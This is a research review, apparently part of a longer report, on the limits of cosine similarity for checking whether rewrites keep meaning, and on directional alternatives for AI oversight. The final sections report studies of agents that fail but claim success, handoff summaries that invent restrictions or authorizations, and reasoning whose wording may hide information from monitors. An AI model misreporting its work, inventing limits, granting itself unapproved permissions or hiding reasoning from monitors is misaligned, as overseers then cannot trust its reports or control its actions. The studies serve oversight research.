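Cosine similarity becomes less informative when a few numbers in the embeddings are much larger than the rest. Suppose two texts have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their second numbers are opposites, but their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first number dominates. Without the first number, the cosine would be −1.

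In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested how much this matters. Anisotropy is the technical term for an uneven spread. The study compared cosine with 18 other formulas on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs, measuring how well each formula's scores correlated with the datasets' labels. The best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001 on the ten models with well-spread embeddings, and by 0.055 on the nine with crowded embeddings. GPT-2, an early language model, had the most crowded embeddings. A single position accounted for 41% of their variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

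Parupudi then removed the ten directions in which each model's embeddings varied most. On the crowded models, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the other formulas shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the dominant directions were probably the cause.

Crowding is unlikely to be the main fault in deployed gates. Most of the crowded models were plain language models not trained to compare texts, while most models built for that purpose were well spread. Crowding raises the scores of all pairs, but Baral's margins allow for this and were still tiny for embeddings. Parupudi's comparison suggests that another simple symmetric formula would not fix a gate that already uses a good embedding model, but it does not test symmetry itself, because all 19 formulas give the same score when the texts are swapped.

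An older criticism is that cosine similarity can be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommendation models, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest from the dot product. Suppose a user has the vector (3, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the films is 0. Dividing the user's first number by 3 and multiplying each film's first number by 3 changes the user's vector to (1, 1) and the films' vectors to (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine is now 0.8. Under one common training objective, both versions are equally good solutions, so the cosine depends on which one training reaches.

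Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models and expected similar or worse problems in deep ones. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training with dot products and then comparing by cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, a developer can't stretch one position without breaking that rule. According to Bouhsine, the widely used sentence-transformers models are trained this way. The two sides largely agree, since Steck and colleagues suggested training with cosine as one remedy. Arbitrary scaling would produce different errors in different models, but dozens of embedding models tend to rate altered near-copies too highly.

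### Omissions and additions

Symmetry matters most when one text contains more than the other. As the ten-claim example showed, a symmetric metric gives the same score when two texts swap roles, so it scores an omission the same as the corresponding addition. This is an error wherever invented claims are worse than missing ones.

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested insertions and removals separately. They inserted Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text, equal to 15%, 50% or 100% of a document's length, or deleted 15%, 50% or 90% of the document. They assumed that similarity to the original should be 1/(1 + p) after a change of proportion p. A metric's result is 1 minus its average distance from that target. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets and, for comparison, the result for a metric that always returns a similarity of 1.

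| Metric | Insertion | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Voyage-3-large | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Jaccard (shared words) | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Always 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

All five embedding models did better on removal than on insertion, on every dataset. On insertion, some did only slightly better than a metric whose score never changes, which suggests that the filler barely lowered their similarity scores. The results can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the similarities were too high or too low.

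The target is also questionable. It is 0.50 for a document doubled in length by filler, but 0.53 for one that has lost 90% of its text. It also favours Jaccard on insertion. If a document has n different words and the filler adds pn new ones, the Jaccard score, which is the share of words in common, is n/(n + pn), the same as the target.

Even with a better target, this test could not isolate the effect of symmetry. Inserting and deleting produce different pairs of texts, and a symmetric metric can give different pairs different scores. A test of symmetry has to keep the same two texts and swap which one is the source.

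*SAGE* also includes more relevant data, human ratings of machine-written summaries for accuracy (whether the facts are correct) and coverage (how much of the important information is included). Goel and colleagues correlated these ratings with each summary's similarity to its source. For OpenAI's larger model, the correlation was 0.38 with coverage and 0.26 with accuracy (converted back from the paper's 0-to-1 scale). The other four embedding models show the same pattern. Cosine similarity therefore tracks omissions somewhat better than factual errors, although a developer using it for oversight may care more about the errors. Symmetry is only one possible reason, since many inaccurate summaries replace a correct fact with a wrong one, and that kind of difference is the same in both directions.

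### Word associations

Several studies compare human asymmetries with vectors directly, but most use word associations instead of similarity ratings. People see a cue word and answer with the first word that comes to mind. In one large collection, 6,000 people responded to 5,018 cues. People often answer "baby" to "stork" but hardly ever "stork" to "baby". Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum used such data in *Topics in Semantic Representation* (2007) to extend Tversky's criticism of geometric models to word vectors. They proposed a model that represents words by their probabilities under different topics.

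Word associations are often strongly asymmetric. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, cite the finding that in more than 85% of pairs, one direction of association was at least ten times as likely as the other.

Vectors with symmetric dot products can still produce such differences. Nematzadeh and colleagues converted the dot products into probabilities:

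p(b given a) = e^(a · b) / Σ e^(a · w)

The sum covers every word w that might be the answer. Suppose the dot product of "stork" and "baby" is 2, and the only other possible answers are "bird", "mother" and "child". The dot products of "stork" with these three are 2, 0 and 0, and those of "baby" are 0, 4 and 4. Leaving out the cue itself,

p(baby given stork) = e² / (e² + e² + e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.44

p(stork given baby) = e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁴ + e⁴) = 0.06

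The numerators are identical, but the denominator for "baby" is seven times as large because "mother" and "child" are much stronger competitors. This makes "stork" an unlikely answer to "baby". Each denominator depends only on the cue, so the asymmetry comes from the individual words, as in Holman's bias formula for similarity ratings.

With this conversion, GloVe reproduced the human asymmetries moderately well. Its ratios between the two directions correlated with people's at 0.48, compared with 0.20 for Word2Vec. Both are older word-embedding models. But replacing cosine with the directional probability hardly improved predictions of how strong each association was, raising the correlation from 0.24 to 0.27 for GloVe and from 0.25 to 0.26 for Word2Vec. Symmetry therefore seems to have caused only a small part of the error, even for data with tenfold asymmetries, unless a better directional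 formula would have improved the predictions more.

Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, had already shown that competition between words can produce asymmetry. In one of their vector models, "baby" was the 22nd nearest word to "stork", but "stork" was the 9,279th nearest to "baby". To model this competition, they divided each cosine by the sum of the cue's cosines with its nearest competitors. Two of their three models then predicted the direction of human asymmetries about as well as the topic model did. The third, latent semantic analysis, did no better than guessing, and Jones and colleagues could not explain why.

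A much simpler predictor, how common the response word is, did about as well as the topic model, so some of the asymmetry may come from a habit of answering with common words. Many of the large ratios probably come from pairs with no responses in one direction. Jones and colleagues counted 38,740 asymmetric pairs, but Nematzadeh and colleagues had only 7,096 pairs with responses in both directions. A missing response does not show that two words are unrelated, because other answers may have come to mind first.

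Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, extended the comparison to BERT and to three collections of associations. For each word pair, they hid one word in Wikipedia paragraphs that contained both, and averaged the probability that BERT gave to the hidden word. On the largest collection, the asymmetries of the larger BERT model correlated with people's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 for GloVe and 0.05 for Word2Vec. Word2Vec learns a second vector for each word, which represents the word as context for other words. Pairing the cue's ordinary vector with the response's context vector raised Word2Vec's correlation to 0.27.

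On three standard collections of similarity and relatedness ratings, the order was reversed. The larger BERT model's scores had correlations with people's ratings from 0.07 to 0.28, while Word2Vec's had correlations from 0.33 to 0.74. The BERT scores came from its probabilities, so this is not a fair test of its embeddings. The results do show that a method can match the direction of people's associations fairly well but match their similarity ratings badly.

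### Whether association measures similarity

"Stork" makes people think of "baby" because of a story about where babies come from, but the two words aren't interchangeable. Griffiths and colleagues placed their work in a tradition that studies how words go together in language rather than deeper conceptual relations. The strength of an association often differs tenfold depending on which word comes first, whereas similarity ratings differ only slightly, which also suggests that word association and similarity rating tasks measure different things.

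Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018), in *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*, tested the difference with two sets of human data. For SimLex, raters were told to score similarity and ignore relatedness, so "clothes" and "closet" averaged 1.96, compared with 8.00 in an older collection without that instruction. For ProNorm, people saw object names and produced words that were related but not similar to them. The researchers then compared Word2Vec's two kinds of vector in different combinations.

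| Comparison | Correlation with similarity ratings | Correlation with related words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Both words' ordinary vectors (symmetric) | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| First word's ordinary vector, second word's context vector (directional) | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The symmetric score was better for similarity and the directional score for association. However, SimLex does not have separate ratings for each order, so accounting for order could not improve a directional score's results there. Still, an embedding's failure to predict associations is weak evidence that it will be unreliable for checking whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning.

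### Analogies

*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* is more relevant because its participants rated similarity, although they compared relations between words, not whole texts. About 1,000 people rated 500 comparisons on a 7-point scale, and each person saw a given comparison in only one order. The order made a significant difference in 77 comparisons, when chance would produce about 25. When participants compared the relation between "angry" and "smile" with the relation between "exhausted" and "run", the average rating was 4.76 in one order and 2.36 in the other. This difference is 40% of the scale's range, far more than Tversky found for countries. The true difference is probably smaller, because this is a striking case picked from 500.

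Order mattered, perhaps because people saw one word pair and thought about how its words were related before they saw the other pair. Someone who starts with "angry" and "smile" may reason that an angry person doesn't want to smile, just as an exhausted person doesn't want to run. Someone who starts with "exhausted" and "run" may reason that running makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make them angry. People compared the two pairs using the relation they saw in the first. If the question had named the relation, much of the asymmetry might have disappeared, so missing context may explain these results better than direction does.

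Something similar could happen when people check AI outputs. A reviewer who reads the source first may check the output for whatever seemed important in the source, while a reviewer who starts with the output may look for different things. Telling both reviewers what the output must keep from the source should bring their verdicts closer together.

### An experiment to test the premise

None of these studies asked people whether one text keeps the meaning of another. A limited search found no study that asked this in both orders and for several purposes. The closest is *Inferring symmetry in natural language* (2020), in which people rated how similar in meaning a sentence is to a version with its participants swapped. For example, "Ann met Bob" and "Bob met Ann" mean the same, but "Ann hired Bob" and "Bob hired Ann" do not. These ratings show which sentences describe a symmetric relation,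 but not whether people's judgment depends on which sentence is the source.

A suitable experiment could use 200 pairs of short instructions and vary four factors:

- **Relation:** the texts have the same meaning, reach opposite decisions, differ in one detail, or differ because one includes an extra detail.
- **Lexical overlap:** half of the pairs of each kind share most of their words, and half share few.
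- **Roles:** each text is the source for some participants and the output for others.
- **Purpose:** participants learn nothing about the use of the text, or they learn one of two uses that depend on different details, such as ordering a drug and giving it to a patient.

Participants would say whether the output could replace the source. Each person should see a pair only once, because rating both orders in succession makes the change obvious. The texts' screen positions should vary independently of their roles. Half the participants should answer a directional question ("Does the rewrite keep the meaning of the original?") and half a neutral one ("Do these two texts mean the same?"), since Gleitman and her colleagues traced asymmetry to sentence form. Several people should write the texts independently, because repairs that worked on Frias's original texts failed on new ones. With two assignments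 of roles, three purposes and 20 answers for each combination, the experiment needs 24,000 answers, or 60 from each of 400 people.

The most useful result would be the accuracy of the best possible symmetric, context-free gate. Such a gate must either accept a pair in all six combinations of roles and purpose or reject it in all six. If most people accept the pair in five combinations and reject it in one, the gate can be right in at most five of the six. Averaging this figure over all pairs gives a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 92% and a real cosine gate is right 60% of the time. Symmetry and missing context would then make only 8 of its 40 percentage points of error unavoidable. To separate the two causes, researchers could recalculate the ceiling for a gate that is given the roles but not the purpose, and for one that is given the purpose but not the roles. They would also have to allow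 for pairs that divide people evenly, since the majority may then differ between combinations by chance.

Premise 4 would gain support if the real gate's accuracy were close to the ceiling and if adding roles or purpose to a score based on the same embeddings removed most of its errors. Tversky's explanation also requires verdicts to change with the roles when the texts contain equal amounts of information, because entailment already explains a change when one text contains more.

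The premise would be wrong if the ceiling were near 100% and most of the gate's errors were reversals with high overlap and restatements with low overlap. Existing results suggest researchers would find this for reversals. The ceiling would probably be lower for pairs in which one text has an extra detail.

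## Scoring methods that use direction and context

Several methods produce scores that distinguish source from output or account for a text's purpose. Some replace the embeddings or add a learned component to them, and one compares two documents in the context of a third. The most widely used method is to ask a language model to judge the texts. Researchers have directly tested only LLM judges on whether an output keeps the meaning of its source. They have tested the other methods on related tasks, such as predicting which of two sentences entails the other.

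### Tversky's contrast model inside a neural network

*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) presents a version of the contrast model that a neural network can learn. Networks learn by making many small adjustments to numbers, which doesn't work if an object simply has a feature or lacks it. The paper therefore gives each feature its own vector. An object has a feature if the dot product of their vectors is above zero, and a larger dot product means the object has more of that feature.

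Suppose text a has the vector (3, 1), text b has (1, 2), and the network has learned three features. The dot products are as follows.

| | Feature (1, 0) | Feature (0, 1) | Feature (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Text b | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Both texts have the first two features, and only a has the third. If the shared part is the sum of the smaller values for each shared feature, it equals 1 + 1 = 2. The distinctive part is 2 for a and 0 for b. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of a to b is 2 − (0.8 × 2) = 0.4, and the similarity of b to a is 2 − (0.2 × 2) = 1.6. The cosine is 0.71 in both directions.

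Many networks end with a layer that uses the dot product to compare the input with a learned prototype of each possible answer. Doumbouya and colleagues replaced this layer with one that uses the new similarity, with the features, the prototypes and the three weights all learned during training. They tried it in an image network and in the language model GPT-2, where they measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text; lower is better).

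| Task | Ordinary layer | Tversky layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bird photos, only the last layer trained | 36.0% correct | 44.9% correct |
| Bird photos, whole pretrained network trained further | 83.6% correct | 83.7% correct |
| Bird photos, network trained from scratch | 61.3% correct | 65.7% correct |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch | perplexity 136.0 | perplexity 125.9 |
| Released GPT-2 trained further | perplexity 20.0 | perplexity 20.5 |

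The GPT-2 model trained from scratch also used 35% fewer parameters, partly because several of its layers shared one set of features. But the advantage disappeared when a whole pretrained network was fine-tuned on the task. In the first row, the Tversky layer had more parameters than the ordinary one, which may explain some of the gain.

None of these tasks needs a directional score, because the network always compares an input with a prototype and never the reverse. But training usually produced an α larger than β, which gives more weight to the input's distinctive features than to the prototype's. Tversky's focusing hypothesis likewise predicts that the subject's distinctive features get more weight than the referent's. The experiments did not compare pairs of texts, so they don't show whether the layer would detect that a rewrite had changed an instruction.

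### Boxes and subspaces

A box embedding represents a text as a region with a centre and a width in every dimension. The containment of box a in box b is the volume of their overlap divided by the volume of a, so the score depends on direction when the boxes differ in size. Suppose a is a 2 by 3 box that lies wholly inside b, a 4 by 5 box. The overlap is 6, so the containment of a in b is 6/6 = 1, and the containment of b in a is 6/20 = 0.3.

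Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPT2BOX*, treat a prompt's box as the set of responses that would satisfy it. Every added constraint rules out some responses, so the box for "writing a romantic adventure story" should lie inside the box for "writing a romantic story". This would be useful for checking rewritten instructions. If a rewrite drops a condition, its box should contain the original's, and if it adds one, its box should lie inside the original's.

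Bhuiya and colleagues used the boxes to find the kinds of prompt that a language model handles badly. In one test, a model had to find a version of a prompt with more constraints. Boxes succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% for ordinary vectors built from the same base model. Much of the gain came from training pairs in which one text entails the other. Without them, boxes reached 68.7% and vectors 62.7%. The vectors gained little from these pairs because their training treated entailment as similarity and ignored its direction.

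Ordinary vectors do better when another component, such as a classifier, supplies the direction. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) compared boxes with a small classifier that takes the embeddings of both sentences and the difference between them as input. On SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, both methods were about 91.7% accurate at deciding whether the first sentence entailed the second. Boxes make the relation easier to see, but they do not seem to improve detection.

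Boxes have two practical drawbacks. Opitz and colleagues point out that a box's volume shrinks towards zero in many dimensions, because it is the product of many widths. A box with a width of 0.9 in each of 128 dimensions has a volume of about 0.0000014. Developers soften the edges of the boxes to make training workable. Moreira and colleagues add that the region outside a box is not a box, so there is no simple way to represent "not a".

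One alternative represents a text as a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. A line that lies in a plane has an inclusion score of 1 in the plane, while the plane has a score of 0.5 in the line. The opposite of a subspace is everything at right angles to it. On 600 test cases that combined simple statements with "and" or "and not", subspaces had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 for the negated cases, compared with 0.49 to 0.69 for ordinary vectors. But the software used a formula to compute each negation from the embedding of the positive statement, without processing the word "not", so the result is little evidence that the method would separate "withhold the drug" from "administer the drug".

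### Divergence heads with separate roles

A head is a small trained component that takes finished embeddings and produces a score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning*, designed one around the Bregman divergence, a kind of distance that can differ between the two directions. It needs a function φ whose graph curves upwards. To compare x with y, draw the tangent to the graph at y and measure how far the graph lies above that line at x:

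D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y)

If φ(x) is x², the result is (x − y)², which is symmetric. If φ(x) is x⁴, then D(1, 2) is 17 and D(2, 1) is 11. In the new head, a neural network learns the shape of φ. The head also transforms the source and target embeddings differently before comparing them.

The directional gap is D(x, y) − D(y, x). A negative gap means that the pair fits better in the given order. For "celery" and "food", D is 0.16 from celery to food and 1.93 from food to celery. The gap is therefore −1.77, which is the right direction because celery is a food. For sentence pairs in which the first entails the second, Huang and colleagues measured how often each head scored the correct order as the better fit. A symmetric score is the same in both orders, so its accuracy on this test is at chance, or 0.5.

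| Head | SNLI | SICK, a second entailment collection |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence without roles | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Divergence with roles | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary small neural network | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the head treat the source and the target differently, and an asymmetric formula did not help much without this. In a separate comparison on SNLI, applying one shared transformation to both texts left the accuracy at 0.70, while separate transformations raised it to 0.88. The ordinary network, which has no special geometry, was the most accurate of the three on direction in all five main collections of words, sentences and biological terms.

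A check on meaning preservation would need to use both divergences as well as the gap between them. A faithful rewrite should have small divergences in both directions and a reversal should have large ones, so the gap could be near zero in either case. Only an omission or an addition should produce a clear gap. The training works against this pattern because it teaches the head to score one order better than the other for every entailment pair, even if the two sentences entail each other. Huang and colleagues also used randomly chosen texts as the wrong partners, which are much easier to reject than an instruction with one word reversed.

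### How much direction the representations contain

A head can only use information that the embeddings contain. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models represent the direction of relations between nouns, such as "robin" and "bird". They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the relation between two words from the model's vectors. It scores each relation as wᵀMv, where w and v are the two vectors and M is a learned grid of weights. This score can depend on the order of the words. For example, if M has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the score is 1 when w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and 0 when the two vectors are swapped.

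Cao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the probe predicted the relation in one order and the opposite relation when the order was reversed. They then subtracted the same probe's score with random vectors. The best result across three language models and six relations was 0.18, for LLaMA-3.1-8B on pairs such as robin and bird. For parts and wholes, no model exceeded 0.07.

The test was deliberately strict, because no word in the test set had appeared in training. Cao and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe for the same kind of relation was over 90% accurate when one of the two words had appeared in training, but under 60% when neither had. A head trained on word pairs might therefore learn that "food" is usually the general term without learning how celery and food are related. The finding by Cao and colleagues covers only nouns, simple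 probes and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Sentences may be easier, since the results on SNLI show that heads can learn a good deal about the direction of entailment from labelled pairs.

### Comparison in the light of a third document

*Semantic Conditional Similarity* takes its context from another text. Albayrakoglu (2026), in *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)*, considers a target document T that may draw on several sources. If two sources share vocabulary, both will look similar to T, even if only one contributed. The method reduces each document to a set of words, removes what the reference source R shares with another source C, and compares the rest:

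SCS(T, R given C) = |T ∩ (R − C)| / √( |R − C| × |T − (R ∩ C)| )

Suppose each letter is a word. If one source is {a, b, c}, the other is {c, d} and the target is {a, b, d}, the first source scores 2/√6 = 0.82 given the second, and the second scores 1/√3 = 0.58 given the first. Swapping the sources changes the score, but this asymmetry is between two sources rather than between a source and its output.

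The method could reduce the influence of stock phrases. For example, if "administer" replaces "withhold" in "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", six of the seven content words still match, so the word-based cosine is 0.86. If another rule in the same protocol contains "study", "drug", "participant" and "report", the method removes those four words. Two of the remaining three match, and the score falls to 0.67. But changing "chest" to "back" instead of changing the verb would give the same score, so the score still doesn't show which word reverses the decision.

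Albayrakoglu demonstrates the method only on made-up sets of letters, where it changes which of three sources ranks first. The method also discards numbers and stop words (very common words), and many stop-word lists include "not". It would therefore miss a change from 5 mg to 50 mg, and might miss a deleted "not". It may be useful for identifying which source a summary drew on, but it is a poor way to check whether the summary is faithful.

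Context can also come from splitting the embedding into parts. In S3BERT, described by Opitz and colleagues, separate parts of the embedding represent aspects such as number, negation and who did what to whom. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have an overall similarity of 0.76, and the parts show that the difference in number lowered the score. A developer could set a stricter threshold for the aspects that matter to a particular use, but would have to choose those aspects before training.

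### LLM judges

A developer can give an LLM judge both direction and context in its prompt, without retraining it. For example, the developer can label one text as the original and the other as the rewrite, explain that a nurse will act on the rewrite, and ask whether any condition is missing. In Baral's comparison, an LLM judge matched the law students' ratings better than any other metric, although it was lenient towards altered clauses.

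The order of the texts can affect a judge in ways that its prompt did not intend. Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated Tversky and Gati's experiment with 21 pairs of countries on eight models, including GPT-4 and several Llama models. They used three wordings and four levels of temperature, which here means the randomness of a model's output. This gave 96 settings. A setting counted as human-like if it met two criteria:

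- Ratings were reliably higher when the less prominent country came first.
- When a single prompt asked for both directions, the two ratings did not reliably differ.

Uprety and colleagues report that only 9 of the 96 settings met both criteria, though their table lists eight. Their statistical test has a 5% false positive rate, so about five settings would meet the first criterion by chance. GPT-4 met both criteria in one of its 12 settings. Three of the eight listed settings compared the two countries using the wording "how similar are", for which Tversky's explanation predicts no asymmetry.

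The second criterion is also a doubtful test of human likeness. Uprety and colleagues assumed that people who see both questions together will give equal ratings, but Aguilar and Medin found an asymmetry only when people rated both directions in succession. Overall, the experiment is weak evidence that these models, all of which are now old, shared the human asymmetry.

Evidence on newer models comes from other tasks. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how the order of answer options affects a model's choice. Most effects were small. In the initial screening, the models favoured the first-listed option by only 2.1 percentage points. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it had to restate its answer freely, but the last option by 23.3 points when the question was yes or no. Because its preference reversed with the form of the question, the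 content of the options can't explain it.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that, in one of two conditions, GPT-4o's evaluations shifted depending on whether a man or a woman came first in the prompt. People's evaluations did not shift with the order, and Claude's did not vary at all in that condition. The effect was small, but it shows that a model can have an order effect that people don't.

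### What a change of order can reveal

At least three things could change a judge's score when two texts are swapped. The judge may be biased toward the text in a certain position. It may give the two texts unequal weight, as Tversky thought people do. Or the swap may have changed the question, because the text that was the source is now the output.

Developers can separate position from role by varying them independently. Suppose text A is a full instruction and text B leaves out one of its conditions. A judge rates from 1 to 10 how fully the output keeps the content of the source, and gives these invented ratings:

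| | Source shown first | Source shown second |
|---|---|---|
| A is the source, B is the output | 4 | 6 |
| B is the source, A is the output | 8 | 10 |

Showing the source second adds 2 points whichever text is the source, so those points are position bias. Exchanging the roles of A and B changes the question, and the average correctly rises from 5 to 9 because A contains everything in B, while B omits something from A. Averaging over the two positions removes the bias and keeps the difference between the two directions. Averaging over the roles as well would give both directions a 7 and make the judge as symmetric as cosine similarity.

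Human-like asymmetry is harder to isolate. The test must ask about similarity and use texts that contain equal amounts of information, such as the instructions with doses of 5 mg and 50 mg. Tversky's account predicts a higher similarity rating when the text with the more striking dose is the referent, and a lower rating in that same arrangement when the judge rates difference instead. A judge that simply gives higher numbers to one arrangement of the page would not be expected to show this reversal.

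### Whether a scorer should copy human asymmetry

A scorer that copies people's judgments, including their asymmetry, can be useful. A company might want to predict how customers will rate two products, and a psychologist might want a model of the ratings themselves. Uprety and colleagues suggest that human order effects could also be useful in dating or mental health applications, though they give no evidence for this. In their other example, order should not matter. If one customer asks a shopping assistant whether phone A is similar to phone B, and another asks whether B is similar to A, both should get the same answer.

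Checks on meaning preservation resemble the second case, because a text's salience has no bearing on whether a rewrite kept a condition. A scorer that copied human asymmetry could accept a change from 5 mg to 50 mg more readily than the reverse, a difference that a developer would struggle to justify to a hospital.

A scorer can depart from human similarity ratings and still have a standard, even if human judgments are the main evidence of what counts as keeping the meaning. Developers can collect judgments on the question that matters. If people say whether a summary adds anything to its source, their answers will have the direction the task requires, and careful wording can remove much of the other influence on their answers. The scorer should then reproduce those answers. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest this is technically feasible, since the heads they trained learned direction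 from labels and separate roles, without human similarity ratings.

### Cost, repeatability and auditing

Cosine similarity takes little compute because software can embed each text once and store the result. On a graphics processor, in batches of 128, Moreira and colleagues measured 0.56 milliseconds per image caption for an ordinary embedding model and 0.68 milliseconds with their subspace component. Embedding 1,000 captions would take under a second with either. Subspaces need more storage. A full 128-by-128 grid has 16,384 entries, over ten times the 1,536 numbers in an embedding from OpenAI's smaller model, although Moreira and colleagues compressed theirs up to fourfold with little loss.

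A judge has to read both texts together. Comparing every pair among 1,000 texts takes 499,500 readings, or 999,000 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Judges are therefore impractical for removing duplicates from a large collection, unless embeddings first narrow the candidates. When an agent rewrites one instruction, comparing the original with the rewrite in both orders takes only two readings, so the number of readings is a much weaker reason to rely on cosine similarity there.

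Cosine similarity gives practically the same score every time if the embedding model stays the same. Trained boxes and divergence heads do too, though results can vary between training runs. Across ten runs, the role-aware head's direction accuracy on SNLI had a standard deviation of about 0.017. Tversky layers were less reliable in a small test, where layers trained from some starting values never learned to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on.

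Judges can vary from one run to the next. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 17.3% of the question-model combinations changed answer at least once in 33 attempts, which included both orders of the options. A gate that runs a judge only once could therefore accept a borderline rewrite in one run and reject it in the next.

| Method | Can it reuse stored representations? | What an auditor can inspect |
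|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Yes | The arithmetic, but not which content produced the score |
| Tversky layer | Yes | Shared and distinctive features, which have no names |
| Boxes | Yes | Which text's box contains the other's |
| Divergence head | Yes | The divergence in each direction and the gap |
| Semantic Conditional Similarity | Yes, as word sets | The exact words that matched |
| LLM judge | No | The prompt, the verdict and any reasons the model gives |

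Word sets are the easiest of these to audit but the worst at representing meaning. Doumbouya and colleagues displayed the features their layer had learned from handwritten digits, and many looked like pen strokes. They did not show comparable features for text.

A judge's reasons are the most useful part of its output for a reader because they can identify the missing condition. However, the same model generates these reasons, and they may not describe how it reached its verdict. An auditor can check a stated omission against the two texts, but if the judge overlooks a change, its reasons won't mention it. Developers can test for such oversights by running the judge on a fixed set of faithful and altered rewrites, with each rewrite shown in both positions, and repeating the test whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

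## Consequences for the oversight of AI systems

Premise 5, that errors about meaning preservation matter for oversight, holds if overseers rely on the scores and a wrong verdict does harm. In a small sample of oversight studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly relied on LLM judges, sometimes with people checking the results, and used embedding scores mainly as a secondary check. Errors in embedding scores are therefore probably more dangerous in deployed software, such as the drift guard that never raised an alarm, than in this research.

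| Use | What the overseer needs | Most harmful error | Usual check in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an agent's work | The record entails the summary, which omits nothing important | Accepting an invented claim or missing an important omission | LLM judge |
| Paraphrase of a model's reasoning | Two-way equivalence in new words | Accepting a paraphrase with a changed step | Instructions to the paraphraser, sometimes human review |
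| Answers before and after an update | Equivalence as answers to the question | Treating a reversed answer as unchanged | No dedicated study found |
| Audit for uniform answers | Two-way entailment, given the question | Grouping opposite positions together | LLM judge of entailment |
| Description of a model's internals | A true description with enough detail | Accepting a wrong description that shares words with the truth | LLM judge |

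### Summaries of an agent's work

An AI agent that works for hours leaves a record too long for most people to read, so a reviewer often sees only a summary. Everything in the summary must follow from the record, and the summary must include whatever would change the reviewer's decision. The reviewer can't tell from a symmetric similarity score which of these requirements the summary failed.

*MCAIR* (2026) studies agents that fail at a task but report success. Its definition uses two yes-or-no judgments, whether the agent completed the task and whether it reported completing it, and counts only overstated reports. For example, an agent that can't open a required file might guess a default value and report that the task is done. An agent that uses a substitute source can still be faithful if it clearly discloses this in its report.

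A judge also needs the right evidence. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares LLM judges given only the user's goal and the agent's final answer with judges given every thought, tool call and result. Its list of errors includes claims the record doesn't support and skipped steps, such as giving a refund without confirming that the customer is eligible. A judge given only the message confirming the refund can't detect the skipped step, however well it compares meanings.

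*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) links each point for review to the smallest set of passages in the record needed to establish it. Some of its examples come from real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. Annotators identified the decision the agent should have left to the user. The objections help show which omissions from a summary would matter.

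Agents also write summaries for themselves when they run out of room for the full record. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looked for permissions and restrictions in these handoff summaries that had no basis in the record. Two AI readers checked the summaries that simple rules had flagged as suspicious, and confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2–2.4% of summaries and an invented authorization in 0.1–1.3%. The true rates could be higher, because the AI readers saw only the flagged summaries. An invented restriction can make an agent seek unnecessary approval, and an invented authorization can make it act without required approval.

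Human reviewers don't reliably catch what automatic checks miss. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who saw an agent's steps along with summaries missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

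### Paraphrases of a model's reasoning

Some developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if the words have their ordinary meaning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, test this by paraphrasing the reasoning and measuring how probable the model's original answer remains. If the probability is p with the original reasoning and p′ with the paraphrase,

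score = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

A score near 0 means that the exact wording doesn't matter. If the paraphrase lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is −0.74. Persistently negative scores suggest that the wording carries hidden information.

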